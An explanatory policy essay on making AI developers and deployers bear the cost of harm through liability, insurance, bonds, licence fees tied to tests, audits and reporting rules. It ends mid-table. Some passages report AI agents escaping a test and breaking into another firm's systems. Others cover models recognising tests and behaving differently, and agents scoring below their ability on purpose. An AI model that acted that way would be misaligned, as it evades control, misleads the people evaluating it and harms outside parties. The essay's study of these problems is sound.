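With $400 billion at stake, the company spends 38% of the ideal amount and leaves more than 12 times as much expected harm as the ideal amount would. These results depend on the assumed effect of spending, which nobody has measured for attacks on this scale. They also depend on the assumption that a court would hold a developer liable for a criminal's use of its model. If courts usually did not, the incentive would be even weaker.

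The best evidence that limited assets make firms careless comes from pollution. Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of Texas oil and gas producers, cited in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), examined a rule that made it harder for them to escape clean-up costs through bankruptcy. Small producers' environmental record improved substantially and their output fell, while most large producers were unaffected.

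Trout also describes an exception to Shavell's argument. Suppose a firm with $10 million spends $1 million on a precaution and a huge accident happens anyway. Its victims collect $9 million instead of $10 million, so they have in effect paid for the precaution. If accidents are common, this subsidy could even make a poor firm too careful. For rare catastrophes the effect hardly matters, because the firm nearly always pays for the precaution itself.

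### When an insurer makes a firm safer

A government can address the judgment-proof problem by requiring firms to buy liability insurance. Suppose a start-up with $1 million in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing $50 million of harm, and a $200,000 safeguard would halve that risk. Without insurance, the safeguard would reduce the start-up's own expected loss by only $5,000, so the start-up would not buy it.

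With full insurance, the start-up would pay a premium of about $500,000 a year. An insurer that could see the safeguard would lower this by $250,000, and the start-up would gain $50,000 by buying the safeguard. If the insurer could not see the safeguard, the premium would stay the same. The start-up would have no financial reason to be careful, because the insurer would pay for any accident. Compulsory insurance can therefore make firms either safer or more careless, depending on what the insurer can observe.

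LawAI says insurers can encourage care by making safety standards a condition of cover, charging safer firms lower premiums, auditing firms, and refusing to pay some claims. American car insurers have also funded research into crash safety and lobbied for compulsory airbags. Trout cites a study in which drivers became 30% safer when they let their insurer monitor them in exchange for a possible discount.

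Other insurers have reduced the number of successful lawsuits rather than the amount of harm. Trout cites research showing that insurers covering employment disputes mostly coached employers to avoid being sued, and that insurers covering cyberattacks hired lawyers who hid damaging information. An insurer pays for liability, so it saves the same amount whether a client prevents an accident or stops the victim from proving the client liable. Trout argues that strict, clear liability reduces this problem because it leaves lawyers less to dispute.

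Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which arranges AI insurance but did not fund the research. Trout expects insurers to improve safety least for small accidents that harm customers, where reputation and existing liability already give firms much of their incentive to take care. Trout expects the most improvement for rare disasters that harm outsiders. Insurers that cover such disasters with large policies cannot wait for a record of claims, so they have more reason to inspect clients in advance.

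But no insurer could cover the $5 trillion loss in Ball's example. Trout estimates that one company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover, or 0.4% of that loss. A company like Microsoft could pay that much from its own assets, so insurance would do little to make it less judgment-proof. Trout expects other benefits, such as shared safety research and more caution about risk than a start-up founder would show. Trout proposes making insurance against catastrophes compulsory, in a way that would encourage one specialised insurer to form, ideally owned by the leading developers it covers. A developer could not meet the requirement through its own insurance subsidiary.

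### The insurance market for AI

Most AI insurance is unintentional. A business that bought a general policy years ago may be covered for its chatbot's mistakes because the policy does not mention AI. The insurance broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is "silent" in this way, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report from late 2026.

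Insurers are now excluding AI from these policies. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard forms for American insurers, published three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for physical injury, damaged property and harms such as defamation. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* describes an "absolute" exclusion from the insurer Berkley that applies to any claim arising from anyone's use of AI. Such broad wording could include predictive text, and courts interpret ambiguous terms in the policyholder's favour.

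It is not yet clear how many deployers have lost their cover. AIG, a large insurer, told an Illinois regulator that it had no immediate plans to use its proposed exclusions, according to *The coverage gap*, a newsletter article. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, called exclusions a "backward step" in a letter to insurers and said it would advise clients to seek cover elsewhere. Losing cover gives a rich deployer more reason to prevent mistakes, because it has to pay for them itself, but a poor deployer goes bankrupt and leaves its victims unpaid.

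Insurers worry most about many claims arriving together. Suppose 10,000 deployers each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If their failures are independent, an insurer that covers them all will pay about $100 million a year and hardly ever more than $130 million. If they all use one model and fail together, the average annual cost is the same, but the insurer will usually pay nothing and, in one year out of a hundred, owe $10 billion. Aon's Kevin Kalinich said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company, but not a failure that affected thousands of companies.

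Specialist policies are therefore small. The reinsurer Munich Re covers AI model errors up to $50 million. *Underwriting the state* reports that Armilla, which sells AI cover through the Lloyd's of London market, offers up to $25 million per risk. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that the largest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it.

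Before selling these policies, insurers often run simulations to find out how often the AI system makes mistakes. This amounts to an audit with the insurer's own money at stake. Armilla also requires clients to give warranties about how they govern their AI. An insurer may be able to refuse a claim if a warranty is false, so the client has a strong reason to keep its paperwork in order. Whether it also keeps its system safe depends on how well the paperwork reflects what staff do.

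Insurance can also shift the cost away from the firm that caused the harm. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the British law firm Stewarts, explains that the victim of such an attack may be able to claim on its own cyber policy, since these policies usually cover unauthorised access by a person or a program. The agent's operator may find it harder to claim on its insurance for what it owes the victim, because its policy may require a wrongful act by the company. If the victim's insurer pays and does not recover the money from the operator, the payment gives the operator no additional reason to secure its next test.

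### Bonds and near misses

A government could require a deployer to deposit money as a bond before it switches an agent on. The deployer could not escape payment by going bankrupt, because someone else would already hold the money. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) includes such a bond in a scheme that lets the people an agent affects decide whether it may run. A large bond also signals that the deployer is confident in its system.

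Chandra and colleagues would cap the liability of deployers that stay within the authorised limits, to make the scheme acceptable to them. Such a cap could undo the bond's effect. A firm with $100 million in assets that posted a $5 million bond in return for a $5 million cap would have much less to lose than before. Without a cap, even a careful small firm may not have the money to post a bond large enough to matter. The scheme excludes catastrophic and irreversible harm.

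AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for the largest losses. Developers would pay interest to investors, who would lose the money they had lent if a defined disaster occurred. Because the investors would bear the loss instead of the developer, the bond alone would not make anyone more careful. The paper therefore proposes adding a surcharge to the interest, based on an independent assessment of each developer's safety practices. A developer could lower its surcharge by improving whatever the assessors measure, whether or not this made a disaster less likely.

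In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil calls some harms "practically non-compensable" because nobody could bring the lawsuit or collect the money. He proposes making firms pay for the risk of such harms through punitive damages, which a court adds to a victim's compensation. The court would award them when an AI system caused a small accident that could have been far worse.

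Suppose a test has a 1% chance of causing a $10 million accident and a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $5 trillion one. The developer can pay at most $800 billion, so $4.2 trillion of the larger loss would go unpaid. The expected unpaid loss is therefore $42 million per test. A court can collect this only when the smaller accident happens, on average once in 100 tests, so it would have to add $4.2 billion to the $10 million of compensation.

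That would be 420 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten times or more would be constitutional. A court would also have to estimate the 1 in 100,000 chance, and even many tests without a failure are weak evidence about a risk that small.

Even a well-calculated award might lead developers to prevent accidents in ways that don't reduce the risk of catastrophe. A developer could avoid an embarrassing lawsuit by stopping its model from submitting false tips to the police, without making the model any less useful to a criminal planning a cyberattack. A reply in the online discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* acknowledges this danger and suggests concentrating punitive damages on accidents whose prevention would also lower the risk of catastrophe, though courts would then have to identify those accidents.

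### Pooled cover and the Price–Anderson Act

The United States has pooled the risk of nuclear accidents since Congress passed the Price–Anderson Act in 1957. A reactor's owner must now buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all large reactors contribute up to about $160 million for each reactor they own, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress decides what further help victims receive.

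The pool pays victims far more than a small owner could. But the owner of the damaged reactor contributes the same amount per reactor as everyone else, about 1% of the pooled money. Its main financial reason to prevent an accident is the value of its own plant, which a meltdown would destroy. An AI developer might not suffer a similar loss, because its model would still work after someone used it in an attack.

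Pooling also gives every owner a reason to worry about the others' reactors. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants. Liability may not have been their main reason for doing so, because the accident had frightened the whole industry.

A proposal on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would use this pressure on AI developers by making them jointly liable for catastrophic damage beyond what the responsible firm could pay. The responsible firm could still lose no more than it owned, so its incentive would not change. Any improvement would have to come from its rivals, who would need to inspect its unreleased models and security. Firms might use what they learned about one another to copy products or agree on prices.

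A government could bear the largest losses instead. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop on the Price–Anderson model, along with licensed organisations to verify AI companies' safety. If the backstop were free, taxpayers would bear the worst risks and developers would have less reason to avoid them.

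In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes charging each developer a compulsory fee based on its risk. Since no record of catastrophes exists, the government would survey experts, including the developers, to estimate the risk. It would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum to discourage them from distorting their answers. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will say, and the method rewards most the answers that are more common than the group predicted. In theory, experts then do best by answering honestly. But if they have all overlooked the same danger, the fee will be too low even if they answer honestly.

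## Can payments and penalties be tied to tests, audits and reports?

Courts act after someone has been harmed, and insurers have to estimate how likely harm is. A regulator could instead license or fine a deployer based on evidence available before an accident, such as a test score, an auditor's report or the firm's own account of its near misses. Each is a proxy measure of the harm prevented, so a firm may be able to improve it without becoming safer.

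### Systems and firms that adapt to tests

AI models are getting better at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models a mix of transcripts from tests and from real conversations and coding sessions, and asked which were which. The models rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors.

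A test can mislead a regulator if a model behaves better when it recognises the test. *SayDo* (2026) examined models that control simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous tasks when its written reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. A regulator might license any robot that acts unsafely in fewer than 30% of such tasks. If suspicion caused the whole difference between the two rates, a model with these rates that recognised every test would get the licence and then act unsafely in 39% of hazardous tasks in use.

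The difference may have other causes, since the most obviously dangerous tasks may also look most like tests. Suspecting a test did not systematically change the outcome. In one episode, the model reasoned that refusing might be right, then concluded that the testers probably wanted it to pour the liquid, and did so.

Training can also make test results harder to interpret. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which training reduced models' covert behaviour but made them more aware of their situation. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising that they were being tested.

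Firms adapt to tests as well. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tried 27 model versions on a popular chatbot ranking before releasing Llama 4, and that a few companies could withdraw scores they disliked. The same tactic would defeat many safety tests. If an unsafe system passes 5% of the time by luck, a firm that submits 27 versions has a 75% chance of at least one pass, assuming the results are independent.

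### A licence that is not worth buying for an unsafe system

One remedy is to charge firms for the test. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a firm pay a fee to enter the market and receive a licence that caps the price it may charge according to its test results. A firm stays out if it knows that its system is unsafe and expects to earn less than the fee, so the regulator does not need to identify such firms in advance.

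Suppose the fee is $1 million, and the licence is worth $20 million to a firm that passes and nothing to one that fails. If unsafe systems pass at most 5% of the time, the owner of one can expect at most $1 million, which only returns the fee. A firm whose safe system passes 80% of the time can expect $16 million, a gain of $15 million. In general, the scheme works if

chance that an unsafe system passes ≤ fee ÷ value of the licence

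and every safe system has a better chance than that. The firm must also pay the fee for each attempt. Otherwise, the firm with 27 versions would pay $1 million for a 75% chance of $20 million.

The more a licence is worth, the stricter the test has to be. Suppose a system counts as unsafe if it makes a fatal error in at least 1 case in 1,000, and passes only if it makes none in the test. For the $20 million licence, the regulator needs about 3,000 test cases. A licence worth $1 billion with the same fee would need about 6,900, and a good system with a risk of 1 in 10,000 would then pass only half the time. The regulator could keep the shorter test by raising the fee to $50 million, but a small, careful firm might not be able to afford that. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that schemes like theirs could strengthen large incumbents.

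The idea comes from work on drug approval. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) puts the chance that a placebo passes the two trials American regulators have traditionally required at 0.0625%. Testing a placebo would therefore pay only if approval were worth more than 1,600 times the cost of the trials. For a faster procedure, the paper assumes a chance of 0.5%, which lowers the threshold to 200 times the cost. A weak test can also let bad products dominate the market. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) gives the example of a test that 5% of ineffective drugs pass. If there are twenty ineffective drugs for every effective one, at least half of the approved drugs will be useless.

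A licence can also gain value as evidence accumulates. Suppose the health insurer's agent must decide more than 90% of claims correctly. Its licence starts at $1 million, the same as the fee. Each correct decision in the test multiplies the value by 1.05 and each wrong one by 0.55, up to a limit of $20 million. For an agent that is right exactly 90% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1, so the insurer cannot expect to gain by entering the test.

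| Errors in 100 test cases | Value of the licence |
|---|---|
| 2 | $20 million (the limit) |
| 5 | $5.2 million |
| 8 | $0.75 million |
| 10 | $0.2 million |

Singh and colleagues tried a related scheme on two programs that sort photographs of land birds and water birds. One relied heavily on the background, because most of the water birds in its training photographs were over water. The other relied on it less. With a fee of 15 and a limit of 250, the first program's licence never recovered the fee, while the second program reached the limit.

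This assumes that firms know their own risks and care only about expected profit. An overconfident start-up might pay the fee for a system that has almost no chance of passing. The test must also resemble real use. If an unsafe system can recognise the test and pass half the time, applying for a $20 million licence is worth an average of $10 million to its owner, and the fee will not deter them from applying.

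### Why a checklist is harder to enforce

Under perfect sorting, every firm that complies with the rule gains by entering and no other firm does. Singh and colleagues prove that a licence can achieve this only if any random mixture of non-compliant systems also counts as non-compliant. (A system exactly on the borderline must count as non-compliant too.)

Suppose a firm has two non-compliant systems and tosses a coin to decide which one produces the evidence. Its expected licence is the average of what the two systems would earn, so if neither can recover the $1 million fee, the mixture can't either. If the rule treats the mixture as compliant, the regulator must therefore either keep out a compliant firm or offer a licence that makes at least one of the non-compliant systems profitable.

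A firm cannot meet a rule about one average score by mixing systems that each fail it. If two systems are each right for less than 85% of patients, so is any mixture of them. But regulators often want a system to pass several tests, and a mixture can pass them all even if each system fails one. Suppose an agent must be right for more than 85% of adults and more than 85% of children. System A is right for 95% of adults and 79% of children, and system B is the reverse, so both fail. A firm that sends each patient to A or B with equal probability is right 87% of the time for both groups, so it complies without improving either system.

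The regulator could tighten the rule until no mixture of failing systems satisfies it. With equal numbers of adults and children, the required average would have to be above 92.5%, because an equal mix of a system that scores 100% for adults and 85% for children and one that does the reverse scores 92.5% for each group. A system that is right for 92% of each group without mixing would then fail. Alternatively, the regulator could require only an average above 85%, but system A would then pass even though it gets more than one child in five wrong.

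A checklist can still sort most firms correctly. Suppose the regulator tests 1,000 adults and 1,000 children, and requires 870 correct decisions in each group. A system that is right for 85% or less of either group passes at most about 4% of the time, so the chance of winning the $20 million licence is not worth the fee. A system that is right for 90% of each group almost always passes. But the test also deters firms that only just comply with the rule. A system that is right for 86% of each group has about a 19% chance of passing each half of the test and less than a 4% chance of passing both, so its owner does not apply.

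### Letting firms choose how to be regulated

The economist Roland Fryer would let firms choose between sets of rules. In *The Economics of Regulating AI* (Fryer, 2026), he argues that current laws ignore information that firms have and regulators lack. He says companies he works with have abandoned hiring algorithms that judged merit better than people did, because the legal risk was not worth it. His account covers only some companies' decisions and doesn't measure the laws' overall effect.

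Under his proposal, a firm on the first track opens its records to a certified auditor and faces lighter rules in return. A firm on the second track keeps its records private but is strictly liable for the harm it causes. The firm's choice reveals something about its type, as with a menu of cost contracts.

Suppose a safe firm causes an average of $2 million of harm a year and a risky one $10 million. An audit costs either firm $1 million, and a bad finding brings a $50 million fine. The auditor finds fault with 40% of risky firms and, by mistake, with 1% of safe ones.

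| | Safe firm | Risky firm |
|---|---|---|
| Audit track: audit plus expected fine | $1.5 million | $21 million |
| Liability track: expected damages | $2 million | $10 million |

The safe firm chooses the audit and the risky one chooses liability, as they would with any fine between $22.5 million and $100 million. A smaller fine would attract risky firms to the audit track, and a larger one would drive safe firms away from it.

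The range disappears if the auditor misses too many risky firms. If audits caught only 5% of them, the fine would have to exceed $180 million to keep risky firms out of the audit track, and no safe firm would then accept an audit. The scheme also fails if liability is too weak. If victims won compensation for only a tenth of the harm, expected damages would fall to $200,000 for the safe firm and $1 million for the risky one, and both would choose liability. A firm with few assets would have the same reason to choose liability. A firm that does not know how risky it is cannot reveal its risk by its choice.

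A deployer faces a related problem when it uses test scores to decide how much freedom to give an AI agent. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) models an agent whose abilities and aims are both unknown. The agent can deliberately score below its ability but not above it. In a simple version of the model, if more capable agents have aims closer to the deployer's, the deployer can do as well as if it knew every agent's abilities and aims. If more capable agents have aims further from the deployer's, test scores don't help, and the deployer does best by giving every agent the same permissions.

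### How large a fine has to be

An audit deters a firm if the fine multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. Suppose the health insurer saves $2 million a year by letting its doctors approve refusals without reading the files. If an audit has a 10% chance of catching this, the fine must exceed $20 million.

Mistakes by auditors raise that figure. If auditors also wrongly fault 2% of insurers whose doctors do read the files, reading them lowers the chance of a fine by only eight percentage points, and the fine must exceed $25 million. A careful insurer would then pay an average of $500,000 a year in fines it did not deserve. An insurer with only $5 million could not pay the full fine, so audits would have to catch more than 42% of offenders to deter it.

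New York City's Local Law 144 is one of the few audit laws for deployers with a track record. Since July 2023, employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants have had to get an independent audit for racial and sex bias every year and publish a summary. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 a year. The city reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the state comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. An employer with a one in 17 chance of detection would face an expected penalty of at most about $32,000 a year. The city also relied on complaints, but three quarters of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right department.

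In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for audits under the law and found 116 by November 2024. These audits covered only about 2% of America's 500 largest companies, almost all of which use software to manage job applications. Some of the remaining companies may not have broken the law, because employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether it applies to their software.

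The law also sets no pass mark, so an employer can comply by publishing a bad result. And missing data can make a tool look fairer in an audit than it is. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women get through the screening. The women's rate is 0.9 times the men's, and federal agencies generally suspect discrimination when this ratio is below 0.8. But suppose another 50 applicants did not state their sex, and five of them got through. If those five were men and the other 45 were women, the true ratio would be 0.59. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often hide a ratio below 0.8.

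### Who pays the auditor

When a firm chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to pass it. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants had to hire auditors to measure their emissions. Audits often sold for less than the measurements cost, which suggests some auditors never took them.

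The experiment covered 473 plants and introduced new audit terms for a random half. The organisers assigned each of these plants an auditor, paid the auditor a flat fee from a central fund, and sent an independent team to repeat 20% of the measurements without warning. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy.

Under the old terms, auditors falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit in 29% of audits. The new terms cut false passes by 80%. Auditors who worked under both sets of terms reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people. The plants also reduced their pollution, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants, which stood to lose most from an accurate report. But the changes were all introduced together, so the experiment cannot show whether, for example, central payment would have worked without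 the repeat visits.

A regulator could do most of this for the health insurer by having a second group of doctors make fresh decisions on some of the refusals an auditor had checked. But for a catastrophe that has never happened, there is no second measurement to compare with the auditor's estimate.

Many evaluations of advanced AI resemble the old system in Gujarat. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her they must be careful what they say because they want companies to invite them back. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026), after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the evaluator METR investigated using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. METR also used a model from the same family as one involved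 in the attack. The investigation therefore depended on the company under investigation, though this doesn't prove that METR's findings were biased.

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common pool, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea. This would copy Gujarat's central fund. Copying the rest of Gujarat's scheme would also require someone other than the developer to choose the evaluator, and someone else to check the evaluator's work.

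Recent American laws are only a partial step towards tying payments and penalties to tests, audits and reports. In September 2026, California passed one law setting standards for independent verification organisations, which assess AI systems, and another creating a register of AI auditors. The state has until January 2028 to certify the first organisations. The governor also asked a group of experts whether to place evaluators inside the leading developers.

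In July, Illinois became the first state to require large AI developers to hire independent auditors, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The auditors must be experienced and have access to all the material they need (DLA Piper, 2026), but the developer still hires them.

A draft bill in Congress from June 2026 would have a federal agency license verifiers, who would report dangerous systems to state and federal attorneys general. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, a group that campaigns for such verifiers, calls this "real accountability paired with due process". The later FRONTIER Act, also still a bill, would require independent audits of the largest AI companies. OpenAI supports the audits but not the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

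These measures mainly apply to developers of the most advanced models, so the health insurer would probably not need an audit under any of them. Legal duties can also change how firms treat an audit. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that firms tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy the law.

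### When reporting a problem costs money

Auditors see only a small part of what a firm does, so regulators also need firms to report their own problems. Fining firms for the problems they report discourages reporting. Suppose one insurer makes 50 serious errors a year and finds 40 of them, while a careless rival makes 100 and finds 10. If both report everything they find and pay the same fine for each error, the safer insurer pays four times as much. The American nuclear regulator had a similar worry about tying money to its safety ratings.

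The regulator could add a penalty for concealment. Suppose reporting an error costs the insurer $100,000, and an unreported error has a 5% chance of being discovered. Hiding the error is then cheaper on average unless the penalty for concealment, charged on top of the $100,000, exceeds $1.9 million. If reporting costs nothing, even a small penalty is enough. But an insurer that never looks for errors has nothing to conceal, so the regulator would also have to require it to keep records and search them for errors.

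In aviation, people can report their mistakes with little risk of punishment. Since 1976, the American space agency, NASA, has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers and others, and has removed their names. If a pilot reports an accidental breach of the rules within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty, except for crimes and accidents. The waiver barely weakens deterrence, because the regulator would never have heard of many of these mistakes otherwise. A similar system for AI could reveal a fault that affects every deployer of the same model. But a regulator could not use the number of reports to set payments or fines, because firms would then stop reporting freely.

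AI laws mostly require reports without offering this kind of protection. California's 2025 law on advanced AI gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. California keeps the reports out of its public records, which protects a firm's reputation but does not excuse it from liability. Both laws concern severe incidents with the most advanced models, so a health insurer would not have to report that its agent had wrongly refused a scan.

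A safe harbour protects a firm from liability if it has taken certain steps. Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a firm has a defence if it discovers its own violation through testing, or through an internal review while following a recognised framework for managing AI risk. This removes one reason for firms to avoid looking for violations, but a firm may take only the required steps. If following a framework costs the insurer $50,000 and protects it from $1 million in expected damages, it would have no financial reason to spend $300,000 on a doctor's checks that the framework does not mention. A narrower rule could stop the regulator from using a firm's own report against it but leave injured patients free to sue.

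Rewards for whistleblowers work by raising the chance of detection. When someone's information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, pays that person 10% to 30% of the money it collects. Someone who successfully sues a company for defrauding the federal government usually receives 15% to 30% of the money recovered. If such a reward raised the chance of catching the careless insurer from 10% to 50%, the fine needed to deter it would fall from $25 million to about $4.2 million, which even the insurer with $5 million could pay.

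A reward for reporting depends on proving that the firm broke a rule. The insurer's medical director has seen doctors approve refusals after a glance, but may have no document to show a regulator. Replacing claims staff with an AI agent also leaves fewer people who could notice a problem and report it.

California's 2025 law bars developers of advanced models from retaliating against certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, but it offers those staff no reward. It does not cover a claims clerk at the health insurer, who would have to rely on general laws about fraud and employment.

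## What can be paid for, required or reorganised when results cannot be seen?

A regulator who cannot see how much harm a deployer prevents may still be able to see what the deployer spends on safety, which precautions its staff take, and who gains when they skip one.

### Repaying part of the cost of safety

In the earlier claims example, a firm under a fixed price spent only 25 cents a claim on safety. The regulator could raise this to the efficient $1 by repaying half of all the firm's costs, but that would weaken the firm's incentive to cut other costs. If the regulator can tell safety spending apart from other spending, it can repay half of the safety spending alone. The firm then spends $1 on safety and still makes its full effort to cut other costs. Total welfare rises to $1.50 a claim, compared with $1.39 under the best scheme that treats all costs alike.

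The right rate again depends on the firm's share of the benefit. A firm that receives a tenth of it needs a 90% subsidy.

Firms can also relabel other spending as safety to collect the subsidy. China's tax cut for research-intensive companies shows how common this can be. From 2008, a company could cut its tax rate from 25% to 15% if it spent a set share of its sales on research. Zhao Chen and colleagues estimated in a 2021 article that about a quarter of the research spending these companies reported was relabelled from other spending.

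Some of the money from a tax credit for safety spending pays for work that companies would have done anyway. Suppose a company spends $100 million a year on safety, and a 20% credit leads it to spend $110 million. The government pays $22 million for $10 million of extra work. It would pay only $2 million if the credit covered just the increase, but it would then have to choose a baseline to measure the increase from. America's first research credit, in 1981, used average spending over the previous three years. Under that rule, a company that spends an extra dollar gets 20 cents now, but its baseline rises for the next three years, which reduces its later credits. At a 10% interest rate, the company gains only about 3 cents overall. Congress switched to a fixed baseline in 1989.

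### Tax credits, purchases and medals

In *Catalytic Regulation*, the law professor Yonathan Arbel (2026) proposes rewards of this kind for AI. Arbel argues that Congress is more likely to accept rewards than penalties, and that paying for research now would help regulators decide what to require later.

He proposes a tax credit for safety research, modelled on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983. Drug companies had neglected rare diseases because few patients would buy the drugs. The Act gave them a tax credit for clinical trials and seven years of protection from competitors, and hundreds of new drugs followed. But companies still had to prove to the drug regulator that each drug worked, and nobody can yet approve AI safety research in that way.

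A company could relabel $1 billion of research that it was already doing as safety research and collect $200 million from a 20% credit. Much research would fit either label because, as Arbel points out, scores on many safety tests rise with a model's general ability. Arbel responds that AI companies already have every reason to invest in capabilities, so it would be irrational to risk their reputations by diverting a modest subsidy to that work. But a company can relabel existing research without diverting any money. A companion paper by Arbel and the tax scholar Mirit Eyal includes attestations and audits to limit relabelling.

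He would also give buyers a tax credit of perhaps 10% on certified AI services. A health insurer that spent $10 million a year on an AI model would save $1 million by choosing a certified one, and foreign developers would have a reason to seek certification too. Arbel compares this to tax credits for efficient appliances, which led Korean and Japanese manufacturers to redesign their products. An inspector can measure a refrigerator's electricity use with a meter, but Arbel's criteria for AI include resistance to deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. The insurer would also receive the credit for choosing a certified model whether or not its doctors read the refusals.

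Under Arbel's "AI Safety Charter", companies with a good safety record would get priority for federal contracts, faster security clearances and access to government data. To spread new techniques, he would let a company patent a safety method but require it to license the method to rivals for a modest fee.

An Italian utility checked 136 points of safety and quality in the work of contractors who maintained its electrical network, and announced that good scores would count in future auctions. Francesco Decarolis, Giancarlo Spagnolo and Riccardo Pacini found that compliance rose from about 25% of the points inspected to more than 80%, with no significant rise in the winning prices. The utility could see whether a worker wore a helmet or had fenced off a trench, and a government that buys an AI agent would have to find signs of safe work that are equally visible.

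Arbel's last proposal is to reward organisations with prestige, for example by giving a presidential medal to about three of them a year. He points to a federal programme that lets workplaces with good safety management fly a special flag. The programme reports injury rates about half the industry average, but a workplace normally needs a below-average rate to join, so the comparison is weak evidence of the flag's effect. Arbel also thinks companies cannot reliably fake the achievements that earn a top place in a public ranking. Meta's 27 private attempts at a chatbot ranking suggest that companies can at least improve their position by choosing which results to show.

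### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new "superalignment" team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team was to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Computing power is one of the easiest inputs to verify, because data centres record which team uses each chip and for how long.

Ten months later the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune, citing people familiar with the team's work, reported that the company had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips. Arbel puts the team's actual share at 1% to 2%.

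The promise was hard to enforce. If OpenAI had 100,000 chips in July 2023 and 500,000 a year later, 20,000 chips would be 20% of the first total but 4% of the second. The company could also have used most of the promised amount in the fourth year, so an outsider could not have proved in May 2024 that it was behind schedule. OpenAI could have made a stronger promise by committing to a number of chip-hours each quarter and letting an auditor read the usage records. Even then, the auditor could have confirmed that the team used the chips, but not that its research made any model safer.

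### Requiring people to check

A regulator can require a precaution instead of paying for it. California has required hospitals to employ a minimum number of nurses since 2004, currently at least one for every five patients on an ordinary surgical ward. Andrew Cook and colleagues (2012) found that hospitals below the standard hired more nurses, but their measured patient safety did not improve relative to other hospitals. Linda Aiken and colleagues (2010) found that hospitals in California and two other states had fewer deaths when each nurse had fewer patients. These findings do not necessarily conflict, because the hospitals with more nurses may have been better in other ways.

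The most common requirement for AI is human review. A California law in force since 2025 bars health insurers from letting software alone refuse care as medically unnecessary, so a qualified clinician must decide. But the clinician may spend very little time on each decision. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna, using a system that flagged claims, had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said the system sped up payment for routine procedures.

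Computer records revealed the 1.2 seconds, so a regulator could set a minimum time for each file. But a doctor could still open a file, wait out the minimum and approve the refusal without reading it. Faking attention would be harder if the insurer had to mix known errors into the files. Airports test their screeners this way, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. If an insurer planted 50 plainly wrong refusals a month and its doctors caught 45, the regulator would have some evidence that they were reading. The test would work only if the planted errors looked like real ones and the doctors did not know which files contained them.

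### Deployers' duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act contains the fullest list of duties for deployers. Article 26 applies to "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants. The table is based on the European Commission's *Article 26*.

| Duty | What an inspector can check | What may stay hidden |
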